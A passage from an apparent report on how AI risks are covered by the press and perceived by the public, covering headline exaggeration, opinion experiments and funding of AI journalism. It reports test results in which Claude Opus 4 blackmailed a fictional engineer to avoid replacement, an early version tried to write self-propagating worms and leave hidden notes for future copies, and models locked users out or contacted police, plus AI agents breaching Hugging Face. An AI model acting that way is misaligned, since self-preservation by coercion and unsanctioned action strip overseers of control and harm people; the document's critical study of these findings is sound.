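| Misinformation | Israel 15.4%, Australia 21.9% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

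Loss of control mostly falls under another category, failures and limitations of AI systems, which made up 21.4% of articles in Israel, 20.0% in the United States and less elsewhere. That category also includes chatbots that work badly, so well under a fifth of the articles can have been about losing control of AI.

Malicious use got far more attention, but much of it was unrelated to catastrophe. Right-wing outlets worried that the government would misuse AI to "push a leftist agenda", and left-wing outlets worried that AI would spread far-right content. Allaham and colleagues found very few left-wing articles about terrorists getting advice on biological weapons. When outlets wrote about AI failures, those on the right tended to mean human extinction or loss of control, and those on the left weak guardrails. A Republican and a Democratic senator could each know that everyone has been reading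 about the dangers of AI but have different dangers in mind.

The political comparison is uncertain because right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, and newspapers with paywalls are largely missing. Earlier research on the British press is also mixed. A 2018 study found that right-leaning papers stressed economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, but a later study of headlines found no strong divide. The sample also ends in October 2024, before Apollo published its scheming paper and long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so loss of control probably gets a larger share of coverage now.

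### From the Claude Opus 4 system card to the headlines

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. One test in it became famous within a day.

Anthropic had asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and given it access to e-mails. These implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The instructions also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the e-mails said the new system shared its values, and more often when they implied that it didn't.

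The researchers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. According to the card, when the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical methods, such as sending pleas to the people in charge. The card describes such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models.

"Rare" and "84%" can both be accurate, because the 84% applies to one artificial situation while "rare" describes the model's behaviour in general. In the same way, a driver might swerve almost every time a deer jumps out in front of her but hardly ever swerve on an ordinary trip. Readers need both facts and a description of the situation, which is too much to fit in a headline.

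Fortune's headline, "Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down", sounds as if the model had threatened a real engineer. In the article itself, Nolan (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived". The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", also leaves out the test, but the article reports nearly all of Anthropic's caveats, including the model's lack of other options.

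The worst headline was Entrepreneur magazine's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025), which turned the 84% into a prediction about the reader. Nothing in the card supports that prediction. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), is easier to defend, because a contrived test is good for showing what a model is able to do.

The Axios article quotes Apollo Research's finding that an early version of the model tried to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. It leaves out Apollo's next words, that these attempts "would likely not have been effective in practice". Axios did make clear that Apollo had tested an early version and had advised against releasing it. But Anthropic thought that this version behaved so badly largely because it was too willing to follow harmful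 instructions. The company had accidentally left a dataset out of its training, and later restored it.

In all these cases, a careful reader could learn from the article or the card that the scenario was artificial. But she could assume only that other people had seen the headline. So the claim most likely to become common knowledge was that Claude blackmails people, without the conditions under which it did so.

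### Where exaggeration enters

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, checked whether reporters are to blame for exaggeration in health news. They compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article did.

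| Exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the press release did | News stories containing it, if the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a mere correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Drawing conclusions about people from animal or laboratory studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the universities' press releases. There was little sign that exaggeration brought more coverage. About 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Caveats didn't seem to put reporters off either. Among press releases about correlations, 69% of those with a caveat and 51% of those without got coverage, though few had a caveat.

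The study is observational. Some findings may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. If so, a more careful press release would help less than the table suggests. A follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that exaggerated causal claims in press releases fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the original study was widely publicized. News stories showed no clear improvement, and the fall in press releases may have been due to chance.

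The blackmail story doesn't fit this pattern very well, because Anthropic's card was careful and the exaggeration was mostly in the headlines. Another finding in the card fits better, because the distortion began with an Anthropic researcher. If a user was doing something seriously wrong, and the model had access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative", it would often lock the user out of systems or email the media and the police. On launch day, the researcher, Sam Bowman, wrote on X that the model would contact the press and regulators if it thought someone was doing something egregiously immoral, but he didn't mention the special instructions.

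VentureBeat collected the replies. One developer wrote, "Nobody likes a rat," and another said he would never give the model access to his computer. Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour was "not possible in normal usage", but by then the outrage had spread. VentureBeat first called the behaviour a "feature" and later corrected this because nobody had designed it.

Labs could avoid some of this trouble by putting the conditions in the same sentence as the result. "Claude chose blackmail in 84% of runs of a fictional test that left it no other way to survive" is still quite alarming. If health research is any guide, reporters would cover it anyway.

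### Does bad press teach labs to say less?

Anthropic got its bad press by publishing a finding it could have kept private. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the worry that other companies would respond by saying less about their own models. In *Claude 4 You*, thezvi quotes David Manheim's comparison to a car company that is the only one to publicly count the people its cars have killed or injured. That company would look extremely unsafe, but it would also have the clearest incentive to bring the number down.

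Goldman's examples of secrecy came before this backlash, so it can't have caused them. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both companies had seen the coverage of o1 the previous December, so earlier bad press might have played a part, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

A month after the launch, Anthropic published more on the blackmail test, as Fortune (2025) reported. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, notes that the company had now tested 16 models and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own. Reporting its rivals' failures was in Anthropic's interest, but the new results also gave the public much more information than the original test had. It was harder to dismiss blackmail as an oddity of one company's training once models from several developers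 had done it.

Anthropic's researchers were still running such tests a year later. In July, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on one with a fictional scenario in which Anthropic was preparing to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of Dario Amodei told Claude to drop the matter, but Claude kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. The Bureau told readers near the top of the article that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, and asked what they can really prove. This was better than most of the coverage in May 2025, but one article doesn't show that coverage in general has improved.

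This evidence doesn't show what other labs do, because outsiders can't count the results that a lab decides not to publish. The former OpenAI employees' accounts of colleagues combing research for unflattering implications give some reason to think that companies anticipate bad headlines. But commercial motives would also explain this filtering, and only a lab's internal discussions could show how much the prospect of bad coverage adds to those motives.

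Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, argues that system cards are mainly for people like him, a small minority who try to keep track of where the technology is going. A lab could take this as a reason to keep publishing them however newspapers report them, but the coverage still matters to labs because they sell to the general public, who read the headlines.

### How far a few stories can carry

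The effect of news coverage on public discussion is hard to measure because editors choose stories people already want to talk about. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, got around this by persuading editors to let them set publication dates at random. The negotiations took almost five years, and 48 American outlets, mostly small, took part in some way.

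Each round of the experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs.
2. Two to five outlets agreed on a specific subject within it, and each prepared an article.
3. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news.
4. A random draw decided in which of the two weeks the outlets would publish. In the other, they carried on as usual.
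5. The researchers compared the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area in the two weeks.

They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. On the first day, the articles raised the number of posts in the policy area by 19.4%. The effect faded and was gone by about the sixth day. Over the week, the articles added 13,166 posts, which the researchers describe as a 62.7% increase relative to an average day. Relative to the whole week, the increase was 10.4%, which is still remarkable for about three small outlets writing one article each.

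The extra posts came from new people as well as from those who already posted a lot. Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view the articles took, but this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because people who already agreed may have spoken up.

That is close to the goal of a campaign for common knowledge, because a public post shows other people that its author cares about the issue.

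The effect may differ for AI, which was not one of the 11 areas. Twitter has also changed a great deal, and the chosen weeks were fairly quiet, whereas a story about AI now has to compete with many others about AI. But larger outlets may have a much greater effect. When The New York Times reported on fracking and drinking water at a quiet moment, posts about water rose by more than 300% in a day. The researchers observed this informally, with no random draw, so other causes are possible.

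Later experiments suggest that news informs people more than it persuades them. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equality. They randomly varied whether the roughly 15,000 participants got true or false news. This had a large effect on what participants believed the facts were, but almost none on their political attitudes or the policies they wanted, at least in the short term.

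If this holds for AI, a news story about a test result could make the result widely known without winning much support for any law. That would disappoint a campaigner whose audience is unconcerned, but it matters less if people are already worried and mainly need to learn that others are too.

### Who supplies and pays for AI reporting

AI companies largely decide when reporters get material about their models. Under an embargo, a company gives reporters a document early if they promise to publish nothing before a set time. This can improve coverage, since nobody can properly read a 120-page system card in an hour. It also gives the company some power over reporters, because the company can leave them off the list next time. Outlets sometimes publish early anyway. VentureBeat reported that Time had leaked the launch of Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic announced it.

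An exclusive goes to one outlet. That outlet has good reason to feature the story prominently, but its competitors have less reason to follow it up, so fewer reporters may check it. Campaigners and forecasters also offer exclusives.

Specialist newsletters depend less on announcements. The newsletter writer who found the passage about the automatic grader on page 139 of the Mythos card had read further than most reporters do. But few people outside the field read these newsletters, and their writers often come from the same circles as the researchers.

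Philanthropists pay for a growing share of the rest. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an American nonprofit, trains each fellow for three months and then places them in a newsroom for nine, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME, MIT Technology Review and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Transformer as a Tarbell project.

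In October 2026 the Tarbell Center said it would spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the center's first grant is $480,000 for an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, two of the best-known US technology journalists. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes the center as close to the AI safety movement.

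The center's accounts support that description. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists about $26 million in grants since 2022. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, gave 89% of that, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who also funds AI safety, gave another 8%. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo personally gave $10,000, which is trivial in size but means that a frequent subject of AI reporting has helped pay for some of it.

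In late 2025 OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about an article by a Tarbell fellow. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) quotes the company's objection that the article mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's funders. The institute has given $150,000, less than 1% of Tarbell's total funding, so this conflict of interest looks small. Tarbell's dependence on Coefficient Giving is a much better reason for concern, because Coefficient Giving also supports many of the organisations that reporters quote.

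Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that critics see the fellows as free labour that tilts coverage towards one ideology. The center replied that attempts to discredit its journalists showed why its funding was so important, which doesn't really answer the charge. The Washington Examiner, although hostile, offers a better defence by conceding that host newsrooms check fellows' stories like any others. It argues instead that the money buys more coverage. NBC News announced major layoffs a month after it took on its fellow, whose salary was paid by an outside funder.

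King and his colleagues' results give reason to worry that a funder who pays for 16 reporters could shift what a country talks about without anyone printing an error. Fact-checking would not detect this influence, because it can't show which stories a newsroom would have run with different funding.

Tarbell's critics blame opponents of the AI companies for talk of extinction, but the Pulitzer Center blames the companies. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accuses large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting stories about extinction. The Center's fellowship gives nine journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate AI's present effects, such as surveillance and data centres. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has hosted Tarbell fellows and now has a reporter in the Pulitzer programme, so at least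 one newsroom has taken money from both camps.

AI companies also fund journalism. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI is funding the entire next round of an AI fellowship programme for local news, half in cash and half in credit for its own products. A local paper that relies on those credits may be more reluctant to investigate OpenAI, just as a newsroom with a Tarbell fellow may run more stories about catastrophe.

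Researchers could test for both kinds of bias. They could use Allaham and colleagues' categories to compare Tarbell fellows' articles with those of other reporters on the same desk, or to compare a newsroom's coverage before and after it received the funding. If fellows wrote far more about loss of control than those reporters, the funding would probably be changing what gets covered. Researchers would need to check the articles separately against the system cards and papers to find out whether fellows also misreported it more often.

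## What audiences believe after hearing a warning

A voter who reads an accurate story about AI agents breaking into Hugging Face may decide that losing control of AI is a real danger. She may still care more about rent. She may want a law on AI for an unrelated reason, such as her son's job, and she may have no idea what her neighbours made of the story. Studies of AI warnings often run together four outcomes:

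- belief that the risk is real, or more likely than one had thought
- the priority one gives it against other problems
- support for a particular policy
- belief about what other people think

Polls show that people's beliefs about a risk can differ widely from the priority they give it, and that results depend heavily on the question. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. Without prompting, about 9% mentioned AI and 58% mentioned climate change. Yet in an earlier survey by the same organisation, 59% of people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36% of objectors, was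 that other problems matter more, which is compatible with thinking the danger is real.

### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that described such narratives as fearmongering and called for discussion of "actual risks" instead.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines and opening passages about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT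 had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 1 to 5 scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a less certain 0.12 in the third. People still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

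One result suggests that warnings about extinction distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests. The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. On balance, the evidence is against distraction, at least in the minutes after someone reads a headline.

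A survey by Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 possible harms from AI. Those who worried more about one harm tended to worry more about each of the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. People seem to have a general level of concern about AI rather than a fixed amount of worry to divide among its dangers.

Warnings about extinction may affect institutions differently from individuals. A voter can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has only so much money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which leaves open whether talk of extinction changes what regulators attend to and what funders pay for. Answering that would require studying agendas and budgets.

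### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a much longer warning than five headlines. In March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised common objections. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

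Attendees answered the same questions on their phones before and after. One was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies go ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, and the middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares record as 50% and 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

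People who had heard only a little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. Nine of the 15 did, and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it, though two people are too few to show a pattern. Agreement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

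The participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median answer at the start was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was no control group, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from the effect of answering the same question again in front of the speaker. Another 40 people took only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Kestin and Soares, who acknowledge most of these problems, were also the moderator and the speaker. The study is decent evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, but very weak evidence about anyone else.

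### Severe warnings and human-like words

The British researchers who compared scheming studies with ape-language experiments objected to describing models as if they had wants and beliefs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes what readers think.

In one study, Americans read seven or eight pages of articles explaining either language models or recommendation systems. Half were told that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other half that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone answered questions before and after reading, and the analysis included 815 people who had passed a comprehension test.

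The wording made little or no difference to most of the views the study measured. The study covered only a single reading session, so years of such language could still have an effect. But when a writer says that a model "tried" to copy itself, the verb alone probably doesn't change many minds.

Hou and colleagues also gave a separate group of 97 people unedited extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms, to check that one session of reading could change anyone's views at all. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had shifted than if they hadn't. They also lost confidence that testing can make AI safe. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to the warnings.

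The shift on testing is less certain than it looks because the researchers, to avoid repetition, asked different questions before and after. Everyone got them in the same order. Any difference in the questions cancels out when two groups are compared, but the group that read the warnings was compared only with its own earlier answers, so harder questions the second time could have produced some of the change. The question about AI's effect on society doesn't have this problem, because it was the same both times.

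If the loss of confidence in testing is real, a campaign that uses evaluators' findings to frighten people could also persuade them that evaluators' tests are not worth much.

### Extinction, or jobs and children

People who want the public to worry about AI disagree about whether to mention extinction. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) recommends mentioning it plainly. It argues that listeners are good at reading social cues, so they learn that the idea is shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and find it easier to take seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI, though a researcher could easily have an actor deliver the same words confidently to one audience and apologetically to another.

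The better argument for plain speaking is that the danger people believe in affects which policies they will support. A voter who fears for her job may be satisfied with retraining grants, and a parent who fears chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit. Neither has a reason to support an international halt to frontier development, which makes sense only to someone who thinks the danger is enormous. The results from Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and from the Harvard newcomers suggest that plain warnings can raise belief in the danger, and ControlAI's signatures suggest that politicians will sign such a warning.

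*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the US Defense Department's AI centre. He doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction, but thinks the book's proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration. So someone who isn't convinced by a blunt warning can still take the policies proposed with it seriously, at least when he has spent years on the subject.

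*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues for starting with everyday harms rather than extinction, because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage most easily with things that touch their own lives. A child's suicide after conversations with a chatbot is easy to imagine. In the paper's search data, interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on such suicides.

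An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time, in 15 rounds, and chose which would be most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked that theme fourth.

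A method like this can only rank messages against each other, so it can't show how strongly any of the 18 themes moved people. It also records what people say would move them, which may be wrong. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial of online advertisements for Extinction Rebellion talks. Focus groups had said they preferred polite requests, but blunt exhortations did better when the researchers showed users different versions at random. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar reason for caution in their own focus groups, where people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

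*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample to the argument about death because it showed mass death and still moved the public. In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract to viewers, who knew about Hiroshima and in many cases remembered bombed cities. Their reply is reasonable, but it suggests that abstraction is more of an obstacle than death.

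Tests from the summer of 2026 had similar results. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the consultants replaced the three men with the story of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had never heard of the breach, many were horrified by it, and catastrophe now seemed plausible to them.

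The consultants also changed other things between rounds. In the new script, they acknowledged that the subject sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Their summary doesn't give the number of participants. It can't prove that the Hugging Face story made the difference, though that is the most likely explanation.

Campaigners may not have to choose between talking about extinction and talking about everyday life, because a real incident is concrete without being about jobs or children. How much they need to say about catastrophe also depends on the policy. People in the July groups supported all six proposals they heard, such as government testing of AI systems and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A campaign for those rules could leave extinction out and probably lose little,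 but a campaign to ban superintelligence would need to discuss it.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, wanted a measure closer to behaviour than stated preferences. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab plans to show different people different harms and record whether they sign a petition or join a group. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), the Lab's research found that AI-enabled warfare worries people most. The network infers that warfare is also the most likely cause of protest, but many people who worry about AI do nothing, which is why the Lab proposed its experiment.

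### Fatalism, fatigue, partisanship and trust

One concern is that people who believe in the danger will become fatalistic and decide nothing can be done. None of these AI experiments asked participants whether they felt able to do anything, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on general psychology and on studies of how people avoid talking about death, including in cancer care. In Arias's study in Mexico, listeners became more pessimistic about the next generation of men. For AI there are only hints, such as the defeatism that ControlAI encountered among some parliamentarians. The readers who lost confidence in safety testing may have been becoming fatalistic, or they may just have formed a more accurate view of the tests.

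Fatigue is harder to study because it develops over repeated warnings, and each of these experiments used one session. Long-running polls give a rough idea. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that the share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. The public heard many warnings in that time and did not, as a whole, stop worrying. But the question covers every kind of risk, so fear for jobs could have grown while people stopped paying attention to warnings about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which concern about loss of control stayed near 60%, and others in which concern about AI's harms fell. Surveying the same people over a year or two would give better evidence than comparing separate polls.

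Researchers have measured partisan sorting for AI better than the other side effects, and so far they have found little of it. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become strongly polarising. They found limited knowledge of AI and widespread pessimism about its effect on jobs. They also recorded signatures on real petitions, which is better evidence than asking people what they would sign. *UK Compass*, based on a survey of 2,774 British adults, reports that protective views are broadly consistent across demographic groups. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal rules is more closely tied to whether people think current EU regulation goes far enough than to party cues.

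Opinion on AI risk could quickly become partisan. Climate change is the usual cautionary example, and similar conditions exist for AI: the US president has called efforts to limit it part of a conspiracy, and left- and right-wing outlets report different dangers. People who know little about AI may also not have divided by party yet because no one has told them which side to take. The conservatives in Engagious's groups accepted specific rules but distrusted "more regulation" in general, so the wording of a proposal may determine whether they support it.

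The available evidence on trust in the speaker concerns AI companies. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. That distrust would explain why the warnings of three company heads failed with conservatives. The survey does not show whether the warnings made the distrust worse. None of these studies show what happens when a forecast fails. A speaker who gives a date for the automation of AI research and turns out to be wrong may lose her audience for later warnings, including correct ones. Researchers could study this by asking people now how much they trust particular forecasters, then asking them again after the dates have passed.

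### Asking people what others think

The largest gap is in the outcome that a campaign for common knowledge most needs to measure.

| Study | Belief in the risk | Priority | Policy support | Belief about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Asked, but not in the main results | Asked, but not in the main results | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Yes, inconclusive on loss of control | No | No | No |
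| Trippenbach and colleagues' message test | No | No | No, only stated readiness to act | No |
| Engagious | Yes, informally | No | Yes, informally | No |

The organisers of the Harvard talk missed a chance to measure the effect of making a shared belief public. About 180 people attended and more than 100 answered each survey on their phones, but nobody asked them to guess how the rest of the room had voted. The organisers could have collected those guesses, shown the real results on the screen and then polled everyone again.

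Studies of other subjects show how to measure whether people misjudge what others believe. A climate survey compared Americans' own views with their guesses about everyone else's, and found that they badly underestimated support for climate policies. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (Syropoulos, 2026) makes the same comparison for a subject closer to catastrophic risk, and finds that Americans underestimate how much their society cares about future generations.

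A test of common knowledge has to go one step further, to what people think others guess. For the sixty lawmakers, an anonymous questionnaire might run as follows:

1. How likely do you think it is that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction this century?
2. Are you worried enough to support a law on the most powerful AI systems?
3. How many of the sixty members, including you, do you think answered yes to question 2?
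4. What do you think the average answer to question 3 will be?
5. How many colleagues would have to support the law publicly before you did?
6. How sure are you, from 0 to 100%, that at least that many would?

Researchers can reward accurate guesses on questions 3 and 4, because they can calculate the correct answers once everyone has replied. Question 5 gives each member's threshold in Granovetter's sense. Question 6 shows whether she is confident enough to act. A further question about how confident she thinks the others are would begin to test for common p-belief.

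Question 4 separates private knowledge from public knowledge. Suppose all sixty are worried but each thinks only ten are. The researchers then tell them the true figure, either in private letters or by reading it out in the chamber. With members who believe what they hear, the answers would look something like this:

| | Actually worried | Typical answer to question 3 | Typical answer to question 4 |
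|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| After private letters | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| After a public reading | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If researchers stopped at question 3, they could not distinguish the effect of the letters from that of the reading. They can't ask about every level of the hierarchy, but they don't need to, because the higher levels follow if members know that everyone was in the chamber and listening, as in Lewis's account. Researchers should therefore also ask who was there and who noticed whom.

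A proper experiment would have to assign whole groups rather than individuals, because a public announcement to a legislature reaches all its members. The United States has 99 state legislative chambers, so 33 could get letters, 33 a public reading and 33 nothing. Many lawmakers would ignore a questionnaire, so starting with town councils or professional associations would be sensible. The researchers should also offer everyone a real public statement to sign, since a member can guess her colleagues' views correctly and still keep quiet.

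Question 4 is the weak point, because people rarely think about what others think others think, and many would repeat their answer to question 3. A pilot could check for this with a harmless fact, such as the date of the next office party. Half the groups would learn the fact in private, and half would hear it announced. If answers to question 4 were the same in both halves, the question would need rewriting before anyone used it to ask about AI.

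## The September 2026 warnings as a test

Nobody had given lawmakers a questionnaire like this by 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could kill everyone. His post drew more than 150 million views in two days, and dozens of members of Congress called for action. Similar warnings had appeared for years with much less effect. The episode gives some idea of how publicity on this scale affects people's beliefs about AI and what they know about each other's beliefs.

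### The July letter

Lab employees had already used open letters to show each other where they stood. In February 2026, hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed one about military uses of AI. They accused the US government of dividing the companies by making each fear that another would give in, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

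"Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development later rather than a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause".

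The letter also didn't mention extinction. thezvi approves of this, because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI called it "softpedaling" and complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security problems or the replacement of humanity by machines. The vague wording probably won signatures, but it also made each one less informative. An engineer who saw a colleague's name on the list could tell that the colleague wanted tools for slowing AI, but not whether the colleague feared extinction.

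A count that thezvi reproduces suggests about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The employee totals come from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers was probably higher. The other 90% at Anthropic may have disagreed, not cared or preferred to keep quiet.

### A resignation and the replies

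Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. His post was partly about what other people believed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. He added that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but told him in private that they were afraid.

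Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, reports that Coxon coordinated an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before posting. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked safety groups to spread the post, and considers this normal practice. A long interview with Daniel Kokotajlo on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day, so it all looked like a well-run campaign, but Lambert thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far.

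Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had worked there for four months, and employees have to stay for six before their equity vests. Giving up the shares was a costly signal that he meant what he said, and it largely answers the charge that he was advertising Anthropic. But he still holds equity in OpenAI, which might also benefit if people think AI is immensely powerful. He was milder in the interview than in his post. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the race would make it do later.

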